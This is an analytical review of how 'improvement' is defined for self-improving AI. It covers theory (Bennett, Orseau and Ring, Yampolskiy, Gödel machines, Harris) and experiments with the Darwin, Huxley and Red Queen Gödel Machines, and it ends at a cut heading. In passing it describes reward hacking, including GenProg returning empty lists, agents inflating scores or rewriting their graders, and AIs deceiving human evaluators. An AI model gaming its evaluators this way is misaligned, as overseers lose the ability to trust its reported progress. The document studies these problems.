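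Whether anyone chose the standard affects who has to answer for it. Suppose a hospital's managers set a scheduling program the target of shortening the average operation, and it does so by cancelling the difficult ones. The managers are part of the program's environment, so it is true that the environment favoured the cancellations, but that description hides the fact that the managers chose the target and could have chosen another. If a self-copying program fills a computer's memory, there may be nobody who chose fast copying as a target, though whoever released the program is responsible for releasing it.

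### Bennett's single task

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to separate the agent, its goals and its environment. Bennett represents performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it, such as the hardware, and $f_3$ is the world in which it succeeds or fails. The same software can behave differently on different hardware, so a claim about the intelligence of the software alone has no definite meaning. Bennett sees the reference-machine problem in Legg and Hutter's measure as an instance of this mistake.

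Bennett's alternative combines body, environment and goals into a task, which consists of a set of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. System A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and others too. If the tasks are beating rock, beating paper and beating scissors, each strategy completes one that the other two don't, so the definition leaves all three unranked, which seems right. But it also can't rank a chess program against a translation program.

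Bennett argues that the least specific rule that fits the examples is the most likely to carry over to new cases. Suppose every example of correct driving shows a car stopping at a red light on a Monday. The rules "stop at red lights" and "stop at red lights on Mondays" both fit, but the first is less specific and also covers Tuesday. Bennett reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the least specific rule generalised 110% to 500% better than choosing the simplest one.

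The argument assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because any other weighting would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But the list of possible tasks depends on the vocabulary used to describe the inputs and outputs, so weights that are equal in one vocabulary may be unequal in another.

If goals are already part of the task, it makes no sense to ask whether the developer or the environment adds them. We can still ask which outputs are correct, but Bennett says that this is arbitrary. They might be all the behaviours that keep an organism alive, or sorted lists in the case of a sorting program. Bennett also treats a system's purpose as whatever the system does, so the disagreement over standards becomes a disagreement about what the system includes. If it is GenProg's final program alone, its purpose was to return empty lists and it succeeded, but if it includes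 the people who wanted sorted lists, it failed.

### An agent computed by its environment

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent computes outside the environment, so the environment can't damage or destroy it. Orseau and Ring remove this separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Their agent's code and memory are part of the environment, which carries out all the agent's computations. The agent therefore has only as much computing time and memory as the environment provides, and it can die.

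They define the best agent as the initial program, up to some maximum length, that has the highest value:

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is its history before then. $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ after $\pi_{<t}$. The utility function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ determines how much each moment counts. The formula has no separate term for the agent's actions, because the environment computes whatever the agent does.

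Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a block of cells, some of which form a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. The agent need not represent this utility function in its code, so it may protect its heart very well without having that as a goal.

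They also mention another utility function, which counts the live cells on the whole grid. Suppose program A keeps its heart intact for 1,000 steps but leaves most of the grid empty, while program B loses its heart after 10 steps but sets off a reaction that fills the grid with live cells. A is better by the first utility function and B by the second, although the environment has the same rules in both cases.

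Orseau and Ring accept that fitness functions operate inside environments, and they even include the programmers in the environment. But a complete description of the environment, $\rho$, still doesn't rank the two programs until someone supplies a utility function, $u$. Survival could serve as $u$, but someone would still have to choose which pattern must survive.

Defenders of the environment's standard could reply that survival is special because an agent has to exist to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to care about survival in long tasks, but it doesn't make survival the measure of success, since program B filled the grid after its heart was gone.

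## What counts as self-improvement under each standard

A change to a program is an improvement only relative to some standard. If a program on Orseau and Ring's grid rewrote itself so that it filled the grid with live cells but soon lost its heart, it would do better by one of their utility functions and worse by the other.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) divides software that changes itself into three levels: self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to evade detection software. This is only self-modification, because the underlying algorithm stays the same. But a virus that escapes detection leaves more copies, so the change is an improvement by the environment's standard.

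Self-improvement makes software perform better at something. For example, an evolutionary algorithm can adjust a program's settings to raise its score on a fitness function. The gains tend to shrink quickly. Yampolskiy imagines running a code optimiser on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the code would stop changing.

A recursively self-improving system also gets "better at getting better". A system that buys more memory runs faster without becoming better at improving itself, so it doesn't qualify, but one that engineers a faster type of memory might. After several rounds, little of the original code may remain, so it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yampolskiy suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that achieves the same goals better. On this account, the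 original goals remain the standard for every later version, so a system that gave up chess for poker would not have improved itself, however well it played.

Even with fixed goals, it can be hard to say which version of a system is better. Yampolskiy asks how we would compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and concludes that "No change is strictly an improvement". That is too strong, since an optimiser that produces the same output in half the time may lose nothing. But the concern is fair for general-purpose systems, where a gain in one area often comes with a loss in another.

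Yampolskiy also reports a formal definition by Matt Mahoney that includes a goal, which is a function $G$ that assigns a number to each output. One program improves on another only with respect to $G$. A program is recursively self-improving with respect to $G$ if it writes a successor that improves on it, that successor writes one that improves on it in turn, and so on without end.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of the $n$th version grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce the $n$th by running the process $n$ times, and writing down the number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits for the millionth version. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice, but he seems to undervalue computation. A proof adds almost no complexity to the axioms behind it, because a program could find it by trying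 every possible proof in order, but the search might take centuries.

### An observer outside the system

Mahoney's result concerns a program that receives no new information from outside. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, also considers a closed system, made up of an agent and everything it interacts with, but puts the standard outside the system. An observer there measures the agent's performance by watching it or testing a copy. If performance keeps rising, the system and the observer together form an "improvement process". The process is self-improvement if the agent's outputs also affect what it learns from later, as when a chess program learns from games against itself.

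If the chess program wins more games by computing longer for each move, it is improving for an observer who counts wins but not for one who measures the electricity used per game.

Schaul gives three conditions for self-improvement to work. The agent needs feedback, because without it the process is only self-modification. In a closed system the observer can't provide this feedback, so it has to come from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function. The proxy's feedback must continue to match the observer's judgment, and the agent can't learn to correct a faulty proxy, because it learns from that proxy.

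The agent's experience also has to cover everything the observer cares about. A chess program that always opens with the same move could get perfect feedback on every game and still never learn to play the other openings. Finally, the agent needs enough computing power and memory, though Schaul thinks a lack of these may be only a temporary obstacle.

Schaul's example is a hypothetical system for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The agent writes mathematical statements and proofs, and a proof checker verifies the proofs. The agent earns one point for each new proof of a statement in a given collection, and it can store useful intermediate results. The observer judges the agent only by whether it has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

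In this example, the agent's points could rise every day for years, which would count as steady improvement by the proxy. The observer's measure would show no improvement, staying at zero until the agent succeeded. Rising points do not guarantee success, because the agent might earn them by proving easy statements that bring it no closer to the hypothesis.

Feedback is harder to arrange for language in general than for proofs. Schaul proposes that agents play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for everything at once. A critic must then decide which games are worth playing, but this takes less precision because the critic can let the agent play a game for a while before judging the effects. The critic still needs a standard for judging those effects, which the games' scores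 do not supply.

### Open-endedness depends on the observer too

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an outside observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable for that observer. One example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could not learn from any of them. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand the designs but might find nothing new. The system is open-ended only for an engineering student, who would find the designs new and could learn from them.

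To make this exact, they suppose that the observer studies everything the system has produced up to time $t$ and then predicts what it will produce at a later time $T$. The error of this prediction is $\ell(t,T)$. The system is novel if, for any $t$ and $T$, there is a still later time $T'$ with a larger expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if studying for longer, up to some time $t'$ between $t$ and $T$, reduces the expected error for the same product:

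$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Suppose a student who has seen ten aircraft predicts the twentieth with an error of 5 and the thirtieth with an error of 8. The sequence is novel to the student because the error is larger for later aircraft. If seeing five more aircraft reduces the error for the twentieth to 3, the student is also learning. A television showing random noise fails the test because it stops being novel once the observer has learned that the noise is random. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

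The observer also decides which errors matter, and so which features of an aircraft are interesting. Hughes and colleagues allow any observer but give priority to human observers, because they want AI to produce things people value.

A system can be open-ended in this sense without improving. A chess program that kept producing subtler ways to lose could be novel and learnable for a human expert while its play got worse. We would need a separate measure of chess skill to notice the decline.

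### Evaluators and equal budgets

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It defines self-improvement as a system's participation in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a judge model or a person, defines "better". Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement has no fixed external standard and may also change the criteria.

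If a program revises its essays to get higher marks from a fixed grader, that is bounded improvement. If the program can also rewrite the grader, a higher mark may mean a better essay or a more lenient grader, and you can't tell which from the mark alone. Nearly all the papers in the survey are about bounded improvement.

Even with a fixed evaluator, the changes may not be the ones people want. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised drafts of literary translations in seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful to the original meaning. A reader who wanted pleasant prose would see a clear improvement, but one who wanted accuracy might see little.

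"Open-ended" means something different here than in the aircraft example. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, open-ended for human players because it kept finding strategies that were new to them and that they could learn from. But the rules of Go determined who won every game, so AlphaGo's improvement was bounded in Chen and colleagues' sense.

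Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents should do more of the evaluation themselves, because effective self-improvement requires an agent to assess its own learning, reflect on it and change how it learns. This would make an agent less dependent on a fixed training routine. However, an agent can misjudge its own progress, so its assessment can't be the only evidence that it has improved.

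It is harder still to show that improvement is recursive. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a series of better agents doesn't show that the ability to produce improvements has grown. Suppose a fixed training routine raises an agent's score from 50 to 60 and then to 70. The agent has improved twice, but the routine hasn't changed. To find out whether the routine has improved, we have to compare different routines.

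*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) restates and applies definitions that Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed for robots. Under these definitions, a robot improves itself if its own procedure, without human edits, makes changes that later versions keep, and the result scores higher with an independent evaluator that the procedure can't read, train on or alter. The changes must also be based on trials in the real world or in a physics simulator.

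For recursive self-improvement, the procedure must also update itself. The updated procedure must then produce a better robot than the old procedure did, from the same starting point and experience and with the same budget. With a larger budget, it could look better just because it had more practice. The gain must also hold across tasks, since a robot tested on familiar tasks might only have learned those. Moving the blocks on a table doesn't create a new task, but requiring a new skill or a new order of skills does.

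Yang and Xu tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model. The model never changed, but the system could rewrite some of the model's instructions. In five runs, the system passed between 18 and 42 more of 99 test episodes with the rewritten instructions than with the original ones. The tests used sequences of skills that the system had never practised.

The system had mostly learned to work within its budget. It could consult the language model at most 14 times per episode, and with the new instructions it needed 14% to 26% fewer consultations. With an unlimited budget, the same changes might have made much less difference. The system had improved at completing tasks, but all seven episodes in which the robot touched the table, which the researchers counted as unsafe, came from improved versions.

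The system also rewrote its method for improving the instructions. The new method produced instructions that scored higher on the tests, but Yang and Xu ran each method only three times, too few to tell whether the new one was better.

### A machine that proves its improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It begins with a program for dealing with the environment, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its assumptions about the environment and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

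$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ is the environment's state, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

The proof searcher searches for a new piece of code and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than carrying on. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which can replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher. Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine switches only if doing so is worth more than waiting. Such changes are optimal only by the given utility function and axioms, although Schmidhuber calls them globally optimal.

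The machine doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of either option. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used routine is worth the moment it takes to install the new code. If the machine's expected lifetime is 100 years, it could also prove that spending ten years building faster hardware will increase its total reward.

The Gödel machine can even change its utility function, provided that it proves the new one better according to the old one. It might serve its original goal better by pursuing a different one, just as Singh and colleagues' simulated creature found more food when its reward also penalised thirst. But a machine built to win at chess would not adopt the goal of winning at poker unless this helped it win at chess. It should not drift towards the poker goal in small steps either, because each proof must also account for the later changes that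 a rewrite will lead to.

This machine combines the three possible sources of a standard. Developers write the utility function, the environment supplies the rewards, and the machine uses the function to judge its own code. It applies only its current utility function, so it can approve changes that look terrible to everyone else. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is an improvement by the machine's own standard, although it leaves the machine unable to improve itself again.

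The example is an exception to a common assumption about AI. Salib (2026) explains in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that standard accounts of catastrophe from AI often hold that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater capabilities help with essentially any goal. If that were always true, the same changes would be improvements by almost every standard, and the choice of goal would matter little. The assumption is plausible for difficult goals in a complicated world, but when a simple routine already earns the maximum reward, extra capabilities only take up time and memory.

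A Gödel machine also can't adopt a change unless it can prove that the change is an improvement, even if the change would have worked well. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Later experimental systems named after it, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, don't require such proofs.

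### Why the goal has to be coherent

Any proof that one version of an AI is better than another has to compare them by a goal that ranks outcomes consistently. Suppose a machine's goal is to paint every wall entirely red and entirely blue. No wall can be both. Repainting a red wall blue achieves one half of the goal but undoes the other, so we can't say whether a machine that paints faster is more successful.

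When preferences form a circle, no option is best, as in rock-paper-scissors. A machine that prefers green walls to red, blue to green and red to blue could repaint a wall forever, with each coat an improvement on the last. A utility function prevents such circles by giving each outcome a single number.

People often have conflicting goals, but we can still recognise some of their improvements. A painter who can't decide between red and blue benefits from paint that lasts twice as long, whichever colour they choose. The argument therefore shows only that we can't judge some changes without a coherent goal.

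### When people set the scores and AIs design their successors

The Gödel machine designs its rewrites and also decides whether to adopt them. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), AIs design their successors, but humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. Harris calls this amount the AI's fitness. Humans might base it on how well the AI performs a task, or on their own judgement of the AI.

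The process starts with one program. Suppose humans give it a fitness of 2, and it has a 75% chance of designing program X and a 25% chance of designing program Y. In the next generation there are $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$ units of X and $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ units of Y. X and Y then receive their own fitness values and design their own successors. Humans choose the fitness values but do not control what the programs design.

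In this model, the humans' scores and the number of descendants can't disagree about a single generation, because the scores determine how many descendants there are. We might expect the average score to rise as a result. A classic result in biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, shows when it does. If offspring are exactly like their parents, then

$$\text{rise in mean fitness} = \frac{\text{variance of fitness}}{\text{mean fitness}}$$

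Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half has a fitness of 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean rises by $0.25/1.5 \approx 0.17$, to about 1.67. Counting descendants gives the same result. The fitter half leaves two descendants for every one left by the less fit half, so the new mean is $(1 + 2 + 2)/3 \approx 1.67$. In the next generation the mean rises to 1.8, and it keeps getting closer to 2 but can't exceed it, because selection alone can't produce a type fitter than the fittest already present.

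When offspring differ from their parents, the average difference has to be added to the effect of selection. If every offspring in the example had a fitness 0.2 lower than its parent's, the mean would fall from 1.5 to about 1.47 despite selection. In biology, most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so a population can settle below its highest possible fitness. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that a type whose mutated offspring mostly remain fairly fit can outcompete a fitter type whose mutated offspring mostly do badly.

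AI successors might differ from their parents far more than this, because an AI could replace its entire design in one generation. Harris therefore models the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree in which no program returns to an earlier design. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, forming a single chain. Fitness along the chain could fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on towards zero. Even if humans scored every program correctly, they might still be unable to stop the decline, because they would have only one program to choose from in each generation.

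An AI could design successors worse than itself, because being good at the tasks humans score doesn't necessarily make it good at designing AIs. A temporary decline might also be necessary to reach a much better design.

### How a weaker program can have the more successful lineage

Suppose one program has a fitness of 1.2 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.0. Another has a fitness of only 0.9, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If each starts with one unit, the size of its lineage is the product of the fitness values so far:

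| Generations | Fitness 1.2, then 1.0 | Fitness 0.9, then 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.56 |

After one generation, the program with the higher score is ahead. After five, the other lineage has $0.9 \times 1.5^4 \approx 4.6$ units, about 79% of the total, while the first has 1.2. Developers who looked only at the first scores and deleted the lower-scoring program would have lost the more successful lineage.

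Harris measures long-run success by a "lineage exponent", the growth factor per generation averaged over a very long time. Here the exponents are 1.0 and 1.5, because the effect of the different start fades over time. When a program's lineage branches, its exponent is at least as high as any descendant's. Some descendants will fall short of their ancestor's potential, and lineages with lower exponents eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population.

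By this measure, the program with a fitness of 0.9 is better than the one with 1.2. But the measure depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so developers would have to predict it. Which program is better also depends on how long they are willing to wait, since the 0.9 program is behind after one generation and ahead after two.

### What locking adds

Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a "locked" copy of itself, a condition called $\eta$-locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself, so a good design survives even if the original's other successors are worse.

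Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Some locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 have a fitness of, say, 1.95, so they multiply by 1.95 every generation. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. An unlocked program with a fitness above 1.9 may multiply by as much as 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies with the same fitness, so it adds at most $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ programs to the rest. The locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 therefore come to make up nearly all of the population, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

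Locking preserves good designs but doesn't create them. If each program in the earlier chain, with fitness values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, produces a locked copy of itself with a probability of 0.1, mean fitness falls to $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ in the next generation. In the long run it returns to 1, because the locked copies of the first program outlast everything else. That is the highest value it can reach, but the population is no better than the program it started with.

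A weaker condition requires only that every program have at least a probability $\eta$ of producing a successor as fit as itself. The population's long-run average growth is then at least $\eta$ times the highest reachable fitness. In the example with $\eta = 0.1$ and a highest reachable fitness of 2, this lower bound is only 0.2, and mean fitness may keep rising and falling.

Without an upper limit on fitness, even locking does not guarantee that nearly all programs are good. A new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all the existing locked copies. If most of the successors it designs are useless, almost 90% of the population can then have zero fitness when $\eta = 0.1$. Mean fitness can still be enormous because the remaining programs are so fit.

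The upper limit concerns only the score, and Harris separately treats the case where deceiving human evaluators raises it. The model also gives each program a fixed fitness, regardless of which other programs are present, which suits a fixed test better than an environment full of rivals. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a population of half rock and half paper has expected offspring of 1.5 for rock and 2.5 for paper. The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.25, so Fisher's formula predicts that the mean will rise by 0.125. Paper's share grows from 50% to 62.5%, but each type now meets more paper and less rock. Expected offspring therefore fall to 1.375 for rock and 2.375 for paper, and the mean stays at 2. When fitness depends on rivals like this, each newcomer can improve on the types it replaces without raising the average.

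## Experiments with fixed and changing evaluators

Researchers have built systems that rewrite their own code and use tests to judge the changes, instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine requires. In most of these systems, developers choose the tests before the run and keep them fixed. A few recent systems also change the evaluator during the run, so we can compare the two approaches.

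### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent, which combined a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with code that let the model run commands and edit files. The model never changed, and the agent could rewrite only the code around it, such as its tools and the steps it followed.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the records of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being picked, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later.

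After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents have to change existing Python programs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so gains in coding skill did not feed back into the search. The other had no archive, and each agent built on the latest version. Both did worse than the full system. The first comparison is some evidence that the improvement was recursive, since the improved agents wrote better modifications than the original agent did.

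The design assumes that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company where some of the researchers work, states this as a result. The assumption is plausible because rewriting one's own code is a coding task. But an agent improving itself also has to decide what to change, while the benchmarks give it a problem to solve.

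Developers chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, which the agents could not edit. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, this is bounded improvement. A score can also rise without any improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure, as happened with GenProg's empty lists, and self-improving agents have sometimes raised their scores this way.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

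Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform. The measures that earlier systems used to pick parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the later success of an agent's descendants.

Their system instead uses the results of the agent and all its descendants together:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

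Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two offspring pass 3 of 10 each. The family has passed 12 of 30, so A's value is 0.4. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two offspring pass 7 each, so its value is 18/30 = 0.6. The Huxley machine ranks B higher as a parent, even though A's own score is better.

This measure's correlation with later success was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The best agent the Huxley machine found solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the best agents from two earlier methods, and the search took less computing time. The method tries to find agents like the program in Harris's example, which starts behind but has the more successful lineage.

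The Huxley machine scores an agent by the tests its descendants pass. This resembles biological fitness, except that the number of descendants doesn't matter in itself, so an agent with a hundred useless descendants would score badly. The developers' benchmark still defines success, and the system only applies it to later generations.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, perfect knowledge of each lineage's prospects would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. One assumption is that an agent's chance of passing a given test never changes. Changing the evaluator breaks this assumption unless the system is carefully designed to preserve it.

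### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends the Huxley machine so that its evaluators improve along with its agents. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Improving the evaluators is useful partly because many tasks have no ready-made test. For example, researchers can test an automated reviewer of scientific papers against past human decisions, but they have no similar set of correct answers for an automated writer.

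Each entry in the archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, evaluators that judge their work, and a "meta-agent" that can edit all of the workspace's code, including its own. In each epoch of the run, one frozen evaluator judges every agent's work while the meta-agents produce new evaluators as challengers.

The system scores the challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The anchor contains papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected for the paper-reviewing task, and proofs that people graded for the mathematical proof-grading task. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over, and the current one stays in a tie.

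The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the level that its true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability given its results so far. An evaluator that was right 5 times out of 5 gets about 0.61, and one that was right 90 times out of 100 gets about 0.84, so a short run of luck is not enough to win.

A new evaluator makes some old scores obsolete. Suppose a coding agent passed 40 of 57 tests, and the old reviewer approved 50 of its 57 programs. When a new reviewer takes over, the system erases the 50 approvals but keeps the test results. If it kept the approvals, an agent judged only by a lenient reviewer could outrank a better one judged by a strict reviewer. To save computation, the new reviewer judges an agent's old work only when the search returns to that agent. The evaluator is fixed within each epoch, so the Huxley machine's theorem can still apply there.

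Iacob and colleagues prove that each replacement raises the score on the anchor if every candidate judges the whole anchor. In practice, the system estimates scores from samples. If each estimate is within 3 percentage points of the true score, the new evaluator could be up to 6 points worse than the old one. The proof also covers only the anchor, and an evaluator that does better there could do worse at judging the agents' work.

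### Results on coding tests

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of the Huxley machine that kept its evaluator fixed:

| Comparison | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| AI-written papers accepted by automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Jumping test, mean height ± standard deviation | 0.306 ± 0.128 m | 0.365 ± 0.053 m |

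DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The final test had only 28 tasks, so the percentages correspond to 23 tasks solved by the Red Queen agent and 21 by its rival. With more reasoning effort, the same agents solved 24 and 23. Iacob and colleagues ran each search once, so a second pair of searches could easily have reversed the order.

The Polyglot test was larger, with 166 tasks, but the difference was only three tasks, 119 against 116. The Red Queen had a clearer advantage in search efficiency, finding its agent with about 26% to 42% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

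In both coding experiments, ordinary software tests guided the two systems, and the Red Queen also had an evolving code reviewer. The reviewer's record makes it doubtful that it explains the Red Queen's better result on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the programs that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues say that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of the failing programs, but it also accepted only 35% of the passing ones, and it took over after the search had found the winning agent.

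Another explanation is that work on the reviewer helped the coder directly. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both used. If this explanation is right, the benefit came from giving the system a second, related task, and the reviewer's verdicts mattered less. The result could also be due to luck, since each system was run only once.

### Results on papers and proofs

The paper-writing experiment had the largest difference. Iacob and colleagues gave 100 papers by each writer to four automated reviewers, which on average accepted 40.5% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the other writer's. The Red Queen writer took about five times as much search to find, but another Red Queen writer, found with nearly the same amount of search as the other writer, still had 38.8% of its papers accepted. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but it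 does not account for the difference, because the averages without it are 43.7% and 25.7%.

All four reviewers accepted more of the Red Queen writer's papers, but their acceptance rates ranged from 5% to 86%. The 40.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the papers would do at a real conference, and no human reviewer read them. The writer may have learned to write better papers, or to write papers that automated reviewers like.

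Iacob and colleagues also wanted to correct a bias. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They therefore had the Red Queen system save the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r$$

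where $p_+$ is its accuracy on papers that people accepted, $p_-$ is its accuracy on papers that people rejected, and $r$ is the share of the saved AI-written papers that it rejects.

Suppose reviewer X correctly classifies 90% of each kind of human-judged paper but rejects only 20% of the saved ones. Its score is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.725. Reviewer Y correctly classifies 80% of each kind and rejects 90% of the saved ones. Its score is higher, at 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.225 = 0.825, even though it agrees with human judgments less often.

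In the experiment, the reviewer that this rule selected accepted AI-written and human-written papers at about the same rate, roughly 30%, although people had accepted half of the human-written ones. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. It is better than those reviewers only if equal strictness matters more than the lost accuracy. The rule also counts every saved paper as a mistake by the old reviewer, but no person checked whether the papers were bad.

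A smaller experiment provides a better argument for replacing evaluators. With a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually got all 75 of its papers accepted. The reviewer could then no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one, so its decisions could not guide the search. When the system could replace the reviewer, the acceptance rate stayed near 90%, which left some room for improvement.

The results for mathematical proofs were mixed. A panel of automated graders gave the Red Queen's best prover an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover and 3.73 for the prover from the fixed-evaluator search. When the panel's scores excluded the grader that evolved alongside the Red Queen prover, that prover averaged 4.03, slightly below the hand-designed prover's 4.08 but above the fixed-evaluator prover's 3.60. The hand-designed prover also earned full marks more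 often, on 55.0% of its proofs compared with 48.3% for the Red Queen prover.

### From walking to jumping

Another experiment fixed the evaluator's rules in advance and changed the task. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During each search, the system scored the reward functions by how well the robot learned to walk with them. Afterwards, the best agent from each search had to write reward functions for jumping, a task not used in the search.

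The fixed version used the same walking task throughout. In the Red Queen version, an obstacle appeared in front of the robot after a while and later became wider. Iacob and colleagues ran five searches of each kind and tested each resulting agent six times. They scored jumping by the greatest height of the robot's torso. The average score was 0.365 m with the changing tasks and 0.306 m with the fixed one.

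The standard deviations over the 30 trials were 0.053 m with changing tasks and 0.128 m with the fixed task. The averages differ by 0.059 m, less than half the fixed task's standard deviation, so the results of many individual trials must have overlapped. Greater consistency may be the more important result. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five with the fixed task. But this could also be chance, because if two of the ten searches were going to fail regardless of the task, both would be in the fixed group about 22% of the time.

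This experiment tests the method better than the single runs on coding because it repeated the whole search. It supports changing the training tasks, as teachers routinely do when they set harder exercises, but it doesn't test whether replacing a learned evaluator helps.

### People still choose the anchor

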